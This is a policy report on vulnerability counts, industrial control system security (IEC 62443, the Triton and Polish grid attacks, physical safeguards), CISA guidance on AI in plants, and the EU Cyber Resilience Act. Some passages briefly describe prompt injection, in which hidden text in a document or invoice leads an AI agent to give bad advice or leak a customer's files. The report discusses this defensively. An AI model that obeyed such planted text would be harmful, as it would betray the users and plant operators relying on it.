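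Trend Micro (2026) reports a record 48,185 vulnerabilities for 2025 and gives a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 for 2026. The number recorded in the first half of 2026 was nearly 50% higher than in the same period of 2025. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) attributes part of the rise to AI.

Some of the increase comes from record-keeping. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, found that records in the first four months ran 46% above forecast and that most of the excess came from GitHub and the security firm VulnCheck. GitHub was adding catalogue numbers to old advisories, while VulnCheck numbers flaws that nobody else has claimed.

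More recorded flaws also don't necessarily mean more attacks. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity said in an August interview with Open Source Security (2026) that the number of exploited vulnerabilities wasn't growing year over year. Help Net Security reported that the patching burden stays flat if one counts only flaws that attackers are using or will probably use soon.

### The patching backlog

Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software. Openwall (2026), which hosts security mailing lists, preserves the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

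| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The patched share rose from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Maintainers patched about three flaws a day between those dates. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more. These figures are somewhat unfair to the maintainers, since many of the reports were recent and Anthropic may have missed some patches. But Anthropic also had about 30,000 more candidates that it hadn't reported, most of which no outside firm had reviewed.

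Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's detailed ledger didn't match its summary figures. In September, the ledger listed 202 findings as fixed, but Anthropic reported 421 in its summary. The ledger listed more findings as withdrawn or duplicate than as fixed. Anthropic's model had rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical in severity, but maintainers gave only 51.3% of them those ratings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells its own vulnerability data and so has some interest in finding fault. Still, most of the findings seem to be real. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of those they reviewed, though Anthropic's figure includes real bugs that maintainers see no need to fix.

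Anthropic calls the ease of finding flaws, compared with the difficulty of fixing them, "a major challenge for cybersecurity", according to The Hacker News (2026). Shostack + Friends Blog is harsher, arguing that models good enough to develop software ought to be writing patches that work. This is a fair challenge, but someone who knows the project still has to check that a patch breaks nothing else, and then users have to install it.

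### The Gold Eagle clearinghouse

To help with the backlog, President Trump ordered a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities in June 2026. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) announced it in July as Gold Eagle, which involves the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War. Its job is to collect reports, check them, merge duplicates and tell companies which patches matter most. According to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), reports arrive through an existing system at Carnegie Mellon University, where software ranks them before analysts take over.

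Merging duplicates would be useful. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some totals fell in November because many of the company's reported findings duplicated its other findings. Several companies scanning the same software will presumably produce even more duplicates. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that a well-run clearinghouse would have "real value". But she doubted that the Carnegie Mellon team had enough analysts, and she warned that a central store of unpatched flaws would be "a juicy target". Alex Stamos, a security executive, saw no need for the government to step in.

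The bigger limitation is that Gold Eagle doesn't supply the missing labour. It coordinates but does not direct companies to fix anything, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). A month after the launch, its value was still unclear. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline, because without one nobody would know whether the programme had helped.

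### Translating old code with AI

AI might also make the redesign cheaper. *LLM4C2Rust* (2026) describes translating old C code into Rust by hand as costly and slow. Conventional tools can translate it by fixed rules, but *C2RustXW* (Yan, 2026) notes that their output keeps C's unsafe behaviour. Language models tend to write safer, more natural Rust, but they may change what the program does.

Yan's system analyses which functions depend on each other and how data moves between them, gives the model that information, and then repairs errors in the output. On whole projects, all of the output was syntactically valid Rust, but it scored an average of 78.87% for behaving like the original, which is too low for an operating system. The result is from March 2026, and current models would probably do better. Researchers have since attempted larger translations, such as whole codebases in *Documentation-Guided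 Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026) and language interpreters in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026).

Even a good translation may introduce new logic errors, while developers have had years to fix flaws in the original code, including those unrelated to memory. Translation therefore makes the most sense for code that handles data from untrusted sources. Vander Stoep reports that Google's Chromium browser project has replaced its parsers for PNG images and web fonts with Rust versions.

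### Finding flaws or removing the class

If programmers add r flaws a year and each lasts τ years on average, the number in the code settles at r × τ. Finding flaws faster reduces τ, while writing new code in Rust reduces r.

Suppose, for illustration, that a team adds 100 memory flaws a year and that each lasts 2.5 years on average, so about 250 are present at any time. If AI search cuts the average lifetime to six months, the number falls to 50, with most of the drop in the first year, and stays there as long as the team keeps writing C++ at the same rate. If the team instead writes all new code in Rust and searches no harder than before, the number takes about four years to reach 50 but keeps falling, to about 34 after five years and 5 after ten. Doing both reduces it to about 5 in two years.

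This comparison favors bug-finding because it counts a flaw as gone once a model finds it, though the flaw remains until users install the fix. Anthropic's backlog suggests that this can take a long time, and attackers can search the same code in the meantime. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how a reporter with no coding experience used two free AI models to find, in six hours, a critical flaw in a WordPress plugin on more than 40,000 sites.

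AI weakens the case for leaving old code alone. The Register reported that Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. If flaws last 2.5 years on average, the formula gives a flaw about a 1 in 49,000 chance of lasting that long, so it probably fails for flaws that are very hard for people to find. Those flaws did little harm while nobody could find them, but AI can now find them, so they matter more.

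Most of the flaws AI has found so far are of the kind that Rust is meant to prevent. Of the 95 CVE records that Anthropic lists publicly, 65 are for reading or writing outside the intended area of memory or for using memory after the program has freed it. Rust doesn't prevent all of these, since two of the 65 are in Rust code. The other 30 include flaws that allow forged certificates and login bypasses, which a memory-safe language doesn't prevent. Rust also wouldn't stop a program from running code hidden in a model file if its designers had allowed model files to contain code. For flaws like these, makers need to either redesign the software in other ways or keep searching for the flaws.

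## Security zones and physical safeguards in industrial control systems

Google reduced Android's memory flaws quickly because most of them were in new code, which it could write in a safer language. The operator of a waterworks or a power station can't rely on new code, because its controllers may stay in service for decades. Many of them also accept commands from anyone who can reach them over the network. Engineers know these parts are insecure, so they divide the network into zones to keep an intruder in one part from easily reaching the rest. They also add physical safeguards that limit the damage even if an intruder controls every computer.

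### Why industrial controllers obey any command

A programmable logic controller is a small, rugged computer that reads sensors and switches pumps and valves. Many controllers receive their commands through Modbus, a protocol from 1979. A basic Modbus message contains a device address, a code for an action, and data such as a new pump setting. It has no field for a password or signature, so the controller can't distinguish an operator's command from an intruder's. This was reasonable in 1979, when the cable usually ran within one building and anyone who could reach it could also turn the valves by hand.

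Companies later connected these networks to their offices, and sometimes to the internet. Duque Anton, Fraunholz and colleagues (2021), in *The Global State of Security in Industrial Control Systems*, explain that industrial equipment designers prioritized efficiency and ease of use, and that many devices are now directly reachable from outside. Replacing these devices is slow because a new controller may require the operator to stop the plant and retest the whole process. *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* (2025), which scanned the internet for 15 common industrial protocols, reports that manufacturers are starting to sell secure-by-design devices, but that owners leave known flaws unpatched for years.

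The 1975 principle of denying access by default is also harder to apply in plants than in offices. An office computer can safely refuse a login when it can't verify the user, but a login screen that keeps a plant operator from stopping an overheating pump may do more harm than an intruder would. A sensible compromise is to let anyone at the machine press the stop button but require a login to change the controller's program, though many manufacturers left that login out.

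### Zones, conduits and security levels

IEC 62443 is a series of international standards for securing industrial control systems. It lets an operator keep weak equipment in service by limiting what can communicate with it. The operator groups equipment that needs the same protection into zones and lists the permitted channels between them, called conduits. Firewalls or other devices block all other traffic between zones.

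Take a small plant that filters river water, adds chlorine and pumps the water to a town. Its operator might divide it like this:

| Zone | Equipment | Target level | Permitted traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Email, billing, maintenance records | 1 | Receives daily reports from the control room |
| Control room | Operators' screens, stored measurements | 2 | Sends settings to the process zone and receives readings |
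| Process | Controllers for filters, pumps and chlorine dosing | 3 | Accepts settings only from the control room |
| Safety | A separate chlorine sensor that cuts power to the dosing pump | 3 | Sends alarms, accepts no commands over the network |

If a billing clerk opens a malicious attachment, the intruder gets into the office zone but has no permitted route to the dosing controller. On an undivided network, the same intruder could immediately send the controller a Modbus message.

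The target levels come from the standard's four security levels, each based on a simple threat model. Level 1 covers accidental or casual misuse. Level 2 assumes a deliberate attacker with simple methods, few resources and general skills, while level 3 assumes sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems. Level 4 assumes an attacker who also has extensive resources and high motivation, such as a state agency. A product can support a high level without the plant achieving it, because the product may be badly installed or its protections left off.

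The standard groups its technical requirements under seven foundational requirements: identifying users and devices, controlling what they may do, protecting system integrity, keeping data confidential, restricting data flow, responding to events in time, and keeping resources available. An operator can set a separate level for each. The dosing controller needs strong integrity and availability because a wrong or missing dose could make people ill. It needs less confidentiality because an outsider who learns today's chlorine reading can't do much with it.

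IEC 62443 also divides security work among three parties. The product maker must follow a secure development process and build in features such as logins. The integrator, which assembles and installs the system, must configure those features and put equipment in the right zones. The operator assesses the risks, sets the target levels, and maintains accounts, updates and backups for as long as the plant runs. This division is realistic because the maker of a pump controller can't know whether it will run a fountain or a chemical plant. But it also lets each party assume that another has dealt with a weakness. Secure by default puts more of the burden on the maker, who would have to deliver the controller with its protections already on.

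### Starting from the worst physical outcome

Zones reduce the chance that an attacker reaches the dosing controller. Engineers who use cyber-informed engineering, a method developed at the US Department of Energy's Idaho National Laboratory, start by assuming that the attacker has reached it. They identify the worst physical outcome and change the plant so that it can't happen or its effects are tolerable. The laboratory's *Cyber-Informed Engineering Implementation Guide* is written for people who design pumps, pipes and electrical systems rather than for software engineers, and presents the method as an addition to existing security standards.

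*Cyber-Informed Engineering Workbook* (Wright and Lampe, 2024) describes a fictional water utility whose staff drive one to two hours to reach remote pumping stations. The utility wants to control the pumps through a cloud service instead. In a slide version of the case, *Cyber-Informed Engineering Water Booster Pump Station Case Study Slides* (Lampe and Wright, 2024), the software vendor and the cloud provider both do well in a conventional security review. They release regular patches, encrypt traffic and have experience with critical infrastructure.

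The engineers then ask what an attacker could do if all of this failed. The worst attack would be to switch the pumps on and off so fast that they break, causing an 18-month outage. The utility can tolerate a stoppage of less than a day but can't afford to replace its equipment. Ideally, it would have a safeguard that works by physics, stays off the network and is easy to inspect. Lampe and Wright suggest a timer relay, a cheap electrical device that can make a pump wait before restarting, whatever the cloud software commands.

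The designers also simplified the pump's controls, an example of Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of economy of mechanism. They had considered a variable-speed drive that takes instructions over the network, but the pump only needed to turn on and off, so they used a plain relay with a 24-volt signal. That left no drive for an attacker to reprogram.

*CIE Analysis Process for Engineered Systems* (Lampe, Ohrt and Smith, 2025) turns the approach into four steps. Engineers define the system's purpose, list its data and operating sequence, work out what an attacker could cause at each stage, and choose safeguards. For the chlorine system in the small water plant, an attacker might block the sensor's readings, replace them with false ones, send the pump a false command, or alter the calculation that turns a reading into a dose. Any of these could cause an overdose, so one physical limit on the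 amount of chlorine would protect against all four.

Suppose the plant treats 1,000 cubic metres of water a day, holds the same amount in a reservoir, and doses chlorine at 2 milligrams per litre. It buys a solution with 125 grams of chlorine per litre, so it uses 16 litres a day. If the dosing pump draws on a 1,000-litre tank, an attacker who empties the tank into the reservoir adds 125 milligrams per litre, 25 times the World Health Organization's drinking-water guideline value of 5 milligrams per litre. If the pump draws on a 20-litre tank that staff refill by hand, the attacker can add only 2.5 milligrams per litre, for a total of 4.5 including the normal dose.

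This works only if the reservoir is full and the chlorine mixes in before the water leaves. With a half-empty reservoir, the total would be 7. The engineers could add a second limit by choosing a weaker pump, which WaterISAC's *'15CFAM' is More than FUN with Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering (CCE)* also suggests for preventing chemical overdoses. At the plant's average flow of about 42 cubic metres an hour, a pump that can't deliver more than a litre an hour adds at most 3 milligrams per litre, whatever command it receives. These limits also work when a sensor breaks without an attack.

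An attacker could also run the pumps against a closed valve until a pipe bursts. A mechanical relief valve prevents this by letting water out when the water pushes harder than the valve's spring. Slides from the American Public Works Association (APWA) describe another safeguard, a pressure switch after each pump that is wired to the pump's controller. The switch wastes no water, but it is a weaker safeguard than the valve if an attacker can reprogram the controller to ignore it.

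Manual operation is a fallback for attacks that stop a plant without damaging it. In the pumping-station case, the utility returns to manual control if the cloud service fails or the vendor reports an attack. It has a contract that provides enough staff for up to two weeks, after which it would need emergency help. Without such a contract, a utility might be able to run its stations by hand for only a day or two, especially if they are hours apart.

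All of these safeguards have drawbacks. The small tank lasts 30 hours, so someone has to refill it every day, including on holidays. It also doesn't protect against an attacker who switches the dosing off and shows the operators a normal reading. To detect this, staff would have to test the water by hand or with a separate instrument.

Idaho National Laboratory writes that engineered controls guarantee that unacceptable consequences are prevented or limited. This is too strong if it means every such consequence, because engineers can only guard against the ones they think of. Still, they are more likely to list every serious harm a water plant could cause than every way to break into its computers. But the evidence for the method is mostly worked examples, and several real attacks give a better idea of which safeguards hold.

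### The Triton attack on a safety system

Many dangerous plants have a safety system that is separate from the ordinary controls. It has its own sensors and controllers, and it shuts the process down if a reading such as pressure passes a limit. In 2017, attackers got into the computer that engineers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia used to program its safety system. They tried to put their own code, later named Triton, on the safety controllers. An attacker who controls both systems could create a dangerous condition and prevent the safety system from shutting the process down.

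The safety controllers had a physical key switch that should have been set to block program changes, but someone had left it in the programming position. The attackers failed anyway, because their code caused a mismatch between the controllers' redundant processors and the controllers responded by shutting the plant down. The plant had also shut down unexpectedly two months earlier, but engineers had taken that for an ordinary equipment fault.

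The shutdown is good evidence for fail-safe design, since the controllers only had to detect a disagreement and stop, without identifying an attack. The key switch is a less reassuring physical safeguard because, although software can't turn it, it depended on people turning it back after every maintenance job. A relief valve would have kept working with the key in either position.

The attack also shows a risk of replacing mechanical protection with a software safety system. A broken pressure controller couldn't disable the safety system, but an intruder could reach both over the network. The water plant's separate chlorine sensor would have the same weakness if an engineer connected it to the control room so that staff could adjust it from their desks.

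### OT:ICEFALL and the limits of certification

IEC 62443 is useful to buyers only if certified products have the protections their certificates imply. In June 2022, researchers at the security company Forescout announced 56 flaws in industrial products under the name OT:ICEFALL. Wetzels, dos Santos and Ghafari (2023) count 53 flaws in *Insecure by Design in the Backbone of Critical Infrastructure*, the academic account of this work. They took apart the software of 45 product families from ten major manufacturers and found at least one trivial vulnerability in every one.

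More than a third of the flaws exposed passwords or other credentials, for example because a product sent them unencrypted or had a fixed password built in. None of the controllers checked a digital signature on the programs that engineers loaded into them, and 78% of the products didn't verify signatures on firmware, the permanent software that runs the device. Only 17% of devices had separate running and programming modes, like those on the Triton controllers. Without signature checks, even these devices are vulnerable during maintenance, when engineers need the switch in the programming position.

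Yet 74% of the products had at least one security certification. Wetzels and colleagues blame the testing, because many certifiers check whether a feature exists without checking how well it works. A tester might see that the engineering software asks for a password and record that the controller has a login. But if only the engineering software checks the password, an attacker can send commands directly to the controller without one. To discover this, the tester would have to work out how a proprietary protocol functions, which takes a lot of time.

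*Qualitative Analysis for Validating IEC 62443-4-2 Requirements in DevSecOps* (2023) describes the ISASecure certification scheme, in which testers scan a product for vulnerabilities already listed in the US national database. Such a scan is unlikely to find a flaw that nobody has reported.

Wetzels and colleagues also criticise the security levels for using vague terms such as "moderate resources". They imagine a teenager who is good at hacking competitions and has a few weeks to spare and some free tools. She could break many proprietary protocols, but it isn't clear whether she is a level 3 or level 4 attacker. Auditors have to guess, so two products with the same level may differ greatly in how hard they are to attack.

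The study found a flaw in every product, certified or not, but this doesn't show that certification is useless, because the headline figures don't show whether certified products had fewer flaws. Some products were certified only at the lowest level, which provides little assurance. Forescout sells monitoring for industrial networks, so it benefits from showing that devices are weak, and manufacturers disputed some of the findings. The researchers came to agree with the manufacturer in fewer than five cases and published between 11 and 14 findings that the manufacturer still disputed. But others can check whether a product lacks signatures or has built-in passwords. A careful buyer should ask what the certifier tested and put the product behind a zone boundary whatever the answer.

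### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during a period of snowstorms, attackers tried to destroy equipment at more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms and at a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers. They also attacked a manufacturer and a smaller heat and power plant. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, covers most of these attacks and compares them to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

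At each farm, one device served as both the firewall and the gateway for remote access. It was reachable from the internet and didn't require a second proof of identity. Many farms had divided their networks into segments, as IEC 62443 recommends. But the same device enforced all the boundaries, so an attacker with administrator rights on it could cross any of them.

Inside, the attackers found many devices with default passwords. Some of the controllers could verify the signature on new firmware, but the feature was off by default, and nobody had activated it. The attackers loaded corrupted firmware that made the controllers restart endlessly. Activating the check might not have saved them, because a flaw in the product allowed attackers to bypass it. Operators' computers with a unique administrator password instead of the default survived because the attackers could not log in.

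The distribution companies lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity because generation didn't depend on the destroyed equipment. This was partly luck, since CERT Polska says the attackers had enough access to risk disrupting generation too. But it also says the national grid would have stayed stable even if all 30 farms had stopped.

At the larger heat plant, ordinary security software stopped most of the damage. It had placed decoy files on the computers, and when the attackers' program began to overwrite them, the software halted the program on more than 100 machines. Physical safeguards would not have protected the data on those machines, which is a fair argument against relying on such safeguards alone.

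Investigators took over three months to reconstruct the attack on the smaller plant, which heats the homes of about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, published in August 2026, traces the attack to a private mobile network that a distribution company used to communicate with energy sites. This network was a conduit in IEC 62443 terms. The company allowed only a simple serial connection between its systems and the controllers at each site, and the wind farm where the attack began followed this rule. But the company had set no rules for the administrative page of the farm's mobile router, which the attackers could reach through the firewall they already controlled.

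The attackers entered the private network from the router, and any device on that network could contact any other. They found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password and was connected to the plant's internal network. They spent a week exploring the internal network, and on 29 December they used the same route to stop several controllers, which shut down a steam turbine and a water treatment system. The plant had presumably relied on the private network to block outsiders. CERT Polska found that this configuration was common in Poland and now recommends blocking traffic between devices on such networks. If a plant can't verify how its provider runs the network, it should trust that network no more than the internet.

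The plant recovered quickly. Its staff reset the controllers, reloaded saved copies of their programs, and kept customers supplied with heat and electricity. They started while the attackers were still in the network, because they didn't know there was an attack. They assumed that contractors working at the site that day had made a mistake, much as the Saudi engineers had suspected a fault before Triton. Resetting the controllers also erased records that investigators later wanted. Recovering quickly was clearly the right priority for the people who needed heat, but a plant could avoid losing the records by sending its logs to another machine as it creates them.

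CERT Polska attributes the attacks to a group linked to Russia's security service, the FSB, but the security companies ESET and Dragos attributed them to a different group (The Hacker News, 2026). A state-backed attacker would belong in level 4 of IEC 62443, yet this one got through many of the devices using default passwords that anyone could look up. Operators who expect only amateurs might therefore misjudge who will attack them, and those who prepare for state-backed attackers might spend heavily on sophisticated defences but leave the default passwords in place.

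Blame is also hard to assign to one party. The manufacturer of some of the protection relays, which disconnect equipment when they detect an electrical fault, had given customers installation instructions that would have disabled the default account. Under the division of duties in IEC 62443, the integrator or operator was at fault for not following them, but under secure by default the manufacturer was also at fault, because the safe configuration took extra work. Since the same mistake occurred at site after site, changing the product would probably have been more reliable than repeating the instructions.

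### What AI may decide in a plant

The same month, CISA and eight other agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance on using AI in such plants. It covers machine-learning models, large language models and agents, and it applies to any operational technology, including the cooling and power controls in AI data centres.

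The guidance sorts uses of AI with the Purdue model, a common way of dividing a plant into layers, from the sensors and valves at the bottom to the company's business network at the top. In the lower layers, it mostly describes small predictive models with narrow tasks. For example, a model in a controller might detect unusual readings, balance loads or help keep the process in a known safe state. Higher up, models might warn operators of early signs of equipment trouble, predict when machines need maintenance, or recommend actions. Language models and agents typically belong in the business layers, where they can work with data exported from the plant.

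CISA's firmest advice is that language models and similar AI "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because they can invent plausible but false information. They may also give different outputs for the same input, which makes them hard to test, and their reasoning is hard to audit. So a language model could summarise a year of pump failures for the maintenance team, but shouldn't decide whether a pump is safe to run.

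The guidance is less strict for other decisions. It tells operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, but doesn't specify a limit. Where AI changes the control logic, operators should set safety thresholds and points at which a person must step in. They should also be able to turn off AI features in the products they buy, and to return to conventional automation or manual control when a model performs badly. A plant that uses a hosted model needs the same fallback for when the provider is unavailable.

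The agencies also want the plant to push its data out to the model, preferably through a one-way conduit, instead of giving the AI system lasting access to the control network. An attacker who takes over the model, or hides a prompt injection in the documents it reads, can then make it produce bad advice but can't make it send a command to a pump. This restriction holds however the model behaves, so it is more dependable than training the model to refuse dangerous requests.

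An AI model's bad advice can still affect the plant if a person follows it. CISA treats human approval as an important safeguard, but warns that staff who depend on AI may lose the skill to run equipment themselves, and that problems can escalate before operators notice them. An operator who has approved 500 good recommendations may not look closely at the next one. The guidance recommends training staff to check the model's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or the sound of a machine.

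One of its examples shows how easy it is to underestimate this problem. A fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk listed is replacing equipment too early. The model could also miss a failure. That might not matter while mechanics still inspect the generator, but could matter a great deal if the company cuts inspections to meet the example's goal of reducing maintenance costs by 15%.

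In cyber-informed engineering, the test is what harm the plant would suffer if the model were wrong and everyone believed it. This is a better test than whether a person approves each action. If the water plant's model recommended ten times the normal chlorine dose and a tired operator entered it, the weak pump would still add no more than 3 milligrams per litre at normal flow. If the model recommended no chlorine at all, neither the pump nor the small tank would help, so the plant would need a separate chlorine measurement that triggers an alarm without involving the model.

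## The EU's legal duties for products and AI models

Many of the devices that attackers damaged in Poland had default passwords, and some shipped with signature checks turned off. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will make it illegal to sell products like that when it applies in full from 11 December 2027. It covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network, from baby monitors to operating systems. Under CISA's pledge, companies could choose how far to go, but makers of products covered by the Act will have to meet every requirement that applies to them or risk large fines.

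The Act mainly concerns products that a customer buys and keeps, so it is unclear how far it applies to AI models that run on a provider's machines. Two other laws cover some of what it leaves out. The AI Act sets security duties for high-risk AI systems and for the most capable models, and NIS2, a directive on the security of important organisations, covers cloud and data-centre operators.

### What makers have to do

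The central requirements are in Annex I of the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). A maker must assess its product's risks, including those from unintended but foreseeable uses, and design the product for "an appropriate level of cybersecurity based on the risks". This is about as vague as CISA's "reasonably protects", but the annex also lists thirteen properties that are more specific, which the product must have wherever they are relevant to its risks.

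A product must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on the market. "Exploitable" means an attacker could use the flaw under practical conditions, so a flaw in code the product never runs probably doesn't count. The product must also come with a secure default configuration. For the Polish controllers, that would presumably have meant a signature check already turned on and no shared password. Where automatic security updates make sense, they must be on by default, with an easy way to opt out.

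Makers must limit a product's attack surface, meaning all the points where an outsider can interact with it. A camera maker, for example, should close a maintenance port that owners never use. The product must also protect the availability of its essential and basic functions, even after an incident, which sums up resilience by design.

Other duties continue after the sale. The maker must fix vulnerabilities without delay and provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter. It must also keep a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the product's components. The list only has to include top-level dependencies, the components that the developers added directly. This is a low bar, because the list can leave out components contained within other components. Many products included the faulty Log4j library only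 in this indirect way, which is partly why the 2021 flaw was so hard to track down.

Annex I is only partly a secure-by-design law. A maker can comply by patching every known flaw in an old C++ image reader, without rewriting the reader in Rust to remove the whole class of vulnerability. The annex also requires techniques that reduce the damage from exploitation. CISA considered such techniques helpful but insufficient.

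Because the Act concentrates on known flaws, companies will have more work to do under it as AI tools uncover more flaws. When a flaw in an open-source component becomes public, every company that sells a product containing it will have to deal with the flaw, and any company that writes a fix must share it with the component's maintainer. This could supply some of the labour that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse lacks, but a maintainer could also receive many slightly different patches for the same flaw.

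### Inspections and fines

For most products, the maker does the assessment itself, declares that the product complies, and adds the CE mark. The rules are stricter for products on the Act's two lists of important products. Makers of browsers, password managers and operating systems can assess themselves only if they follow harmonised standards or an equivalent. Makers of firewalls and of hypervisors, the software that lets several customers share one machine, need an outside assessor. Inference servers are on neither list, so their makers can generally assess themselves, even though a flaw in one may expose many customers' data.

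Self-assessment gives buyers little assurance unless someone checks it. National authorities can demand a maker's documents and run coordinated sweeps in which inspectors buy products under a false identity. A company that breaks the main requirements or the reporting rules faces a fine of up to €15 million, or up to 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover if that turnover is above €600 million.

The main requirements don't apply to products that were on the market before 11 December 2027, unless the maker substantially modifies them afterwards. A pump controller from 2015 can therefore keep its default password, so its operator will still need zones and physical safeguards.

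### Reporting attacks within 24 hours

The reporting duties started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and they do cover older products. Makers must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the deadlines. Once a maker learns of the exploitation or incident, it has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available for a vulnerability, or a month after the fuller notification for a severe incident.

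The deadlines depend on when a maker "becomes aware". SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a security consultancy's summary of the European Commission's July 2026 guidance, explains that they start once an initial assessment establishes with reasonable certainty that a vulnerability has been exploited. A published attack method that nobody has used doesn't start them. The rule is sensible, but a company that assesses slowly will also report later, and outsiders will find it hard to tell whether the company delayed deliberately.

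These rules don't fit prompt injection well. The Act defines a vulnerability as any "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and prompt injection seems to qualify. If hidden text in an invoice makes an AI agent leak a customer's files, the agent's maker probably has to send a warning within 24 hours. But the final report is due only after a corrective or mitigating measure exists, and for prompt injection the maker may have only a partial safeguard to offer.

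There is little evidence yet on how well the reporting system works. Makers report through a single platform run by ENISA. The platform was still not live on 29 June 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026), but was running by 14 September, according to Markovic's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026). Ireland's cybersecurity centre has an emergency email address for use only when ENISA has declared the platform offline, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*. ENISA does not appear to have published any counts of notifications.

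Even a count of reports would be hard to interpret. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey by OpenSSF and Linux Foundation Research in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the Act, up from the year before. Greenbone sells vulnerability scanners and so benefits from alarm about the deadline, but it didn't run the survey. If most makers don't know about the duty, a low number of reports won't show that attacks are rare.

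### An app with its maker's own hosted model

The Act treats a product and its "remote data processing" as a single product. This term covers processing at a distance if the product could not perform one of its functions without it and the maker designed the software or had it developed under its own responsibility. SCHUTZWERK reports that any function counts, not only the main one, and that renting the servers from a cloud company makes no difference.

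A company that sells a desktop office assistant and runs its own model for it therefore has to secure the hosted part too. The server that answers the assistant's requests must control access, protect customers' data and receive security updates. If the model becomes unavailable, the app should presumably still let users open and export their files. The Cyber Resilience Act does not cover the company's whole network. A thief who copied the model weights through the serving software would be exploiting part of the product, but a separate research cluster that held the same weights would probably not count as part of it.

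If the assistant instead relies on another company's model, that model is normally a dependency and not part of the product. The assistant's maker must still check the model with a level of care that fits the risk. Under the guidance, the maker can't use a vague warning to shift a design problem to the customer. For example, SCHUTZWERK says that telling customers to use a product only on trusted networks doesn't replace a login. By the same reasoning, a warning not to open untrusted invoices shouldn't excuse an agent that follows any instructions it finds in an invoice.

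Whether the Act covers a chatbot also depends on how people access it. Websites that don't support a product's functions are outside the Act, so a chatbot that people use only in a browser is probably outside it too. Once its developer releases a phone app for the same chatbot, the Act covers the servers behind the app. This distinction is odd because an attacker could exploit the same server flaw in both cases.

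### A model sold only through an API

Some companies sell access to a model only through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests and receive answers, so the customer never gets a copy of the model. The Act's recitals, which explain the law but aren't binding, point to NIS2 as the law for cloud services such as software as a service. The Act's definition of remote data processing supports this reading, because it would have little purpose if every hosted service were already a product.

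But the articles themselves are less clear. DIGITALEUROPE's *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025) complained that the recitals "purport to exclude" cloud services while the text is ambiguous. DIGITALEUROPE represents technology companies, which would mostly prefer a narrow scope, but it is right about the ambiguity. A March 2026 draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) described making software available "for download or remote access" as creating a new copy for the user. Read literally, that could make a hosted model a product. The law firm Noerr notes that the final guidance also covers which software as a service falls within scope, but only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

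An API-only model might also come within scope through its client library, the small package that customers install to connect their software to the model. The library is software that the provider supplies to support a paid service, so it may count as a product. If it does, the model looks like the library's remote data processing, because the library does nothing useful without the model. This argument would cover most commercial models, which seems to be more than the recitals intend. A bare API is probably outside the Act, but a cautious provider that publishes a client library should not rely on that.

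### A model that anyone can download

The weights of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, may not be software. The Act defines software as computer code, and the European Commission explained in its draft that this means instructions, either for a processor or in a programming language. Weights are numbers that software reads, so a release of weights alone may be data. But most developers publish them with code for running the model, and that code is clearly software.

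The Act also applies only to products supplied in the course of a commercial activity, which can include free products. Its duties for manufacturers don't cover open-source software that the maker doesn't monetise, so a university that publishes an open-source model and earns nothing from it has no such duties. A company that gives a model away to attract customers to its paid hosting is more likely to have them, because the Act treats an intention to monetise other services as a sign of commercial activity.

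Many open-weight models may not qualify for the open-source rules, which require openly shared source code and a licence that lets everyone use, modify and redistribute the software. A licence that bans certain uses or excludes large competitors doesn't meet this requirement. People also disagree about what counts as a model's source code, since most developers publish neither their training data nor the code that processed it.

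An organisation that provides long-term support for open-source software but isn't its manufacturer can be a "steward", which has light duties and faces no fines. A website isn't supplying a product just because it hosts model files for others.

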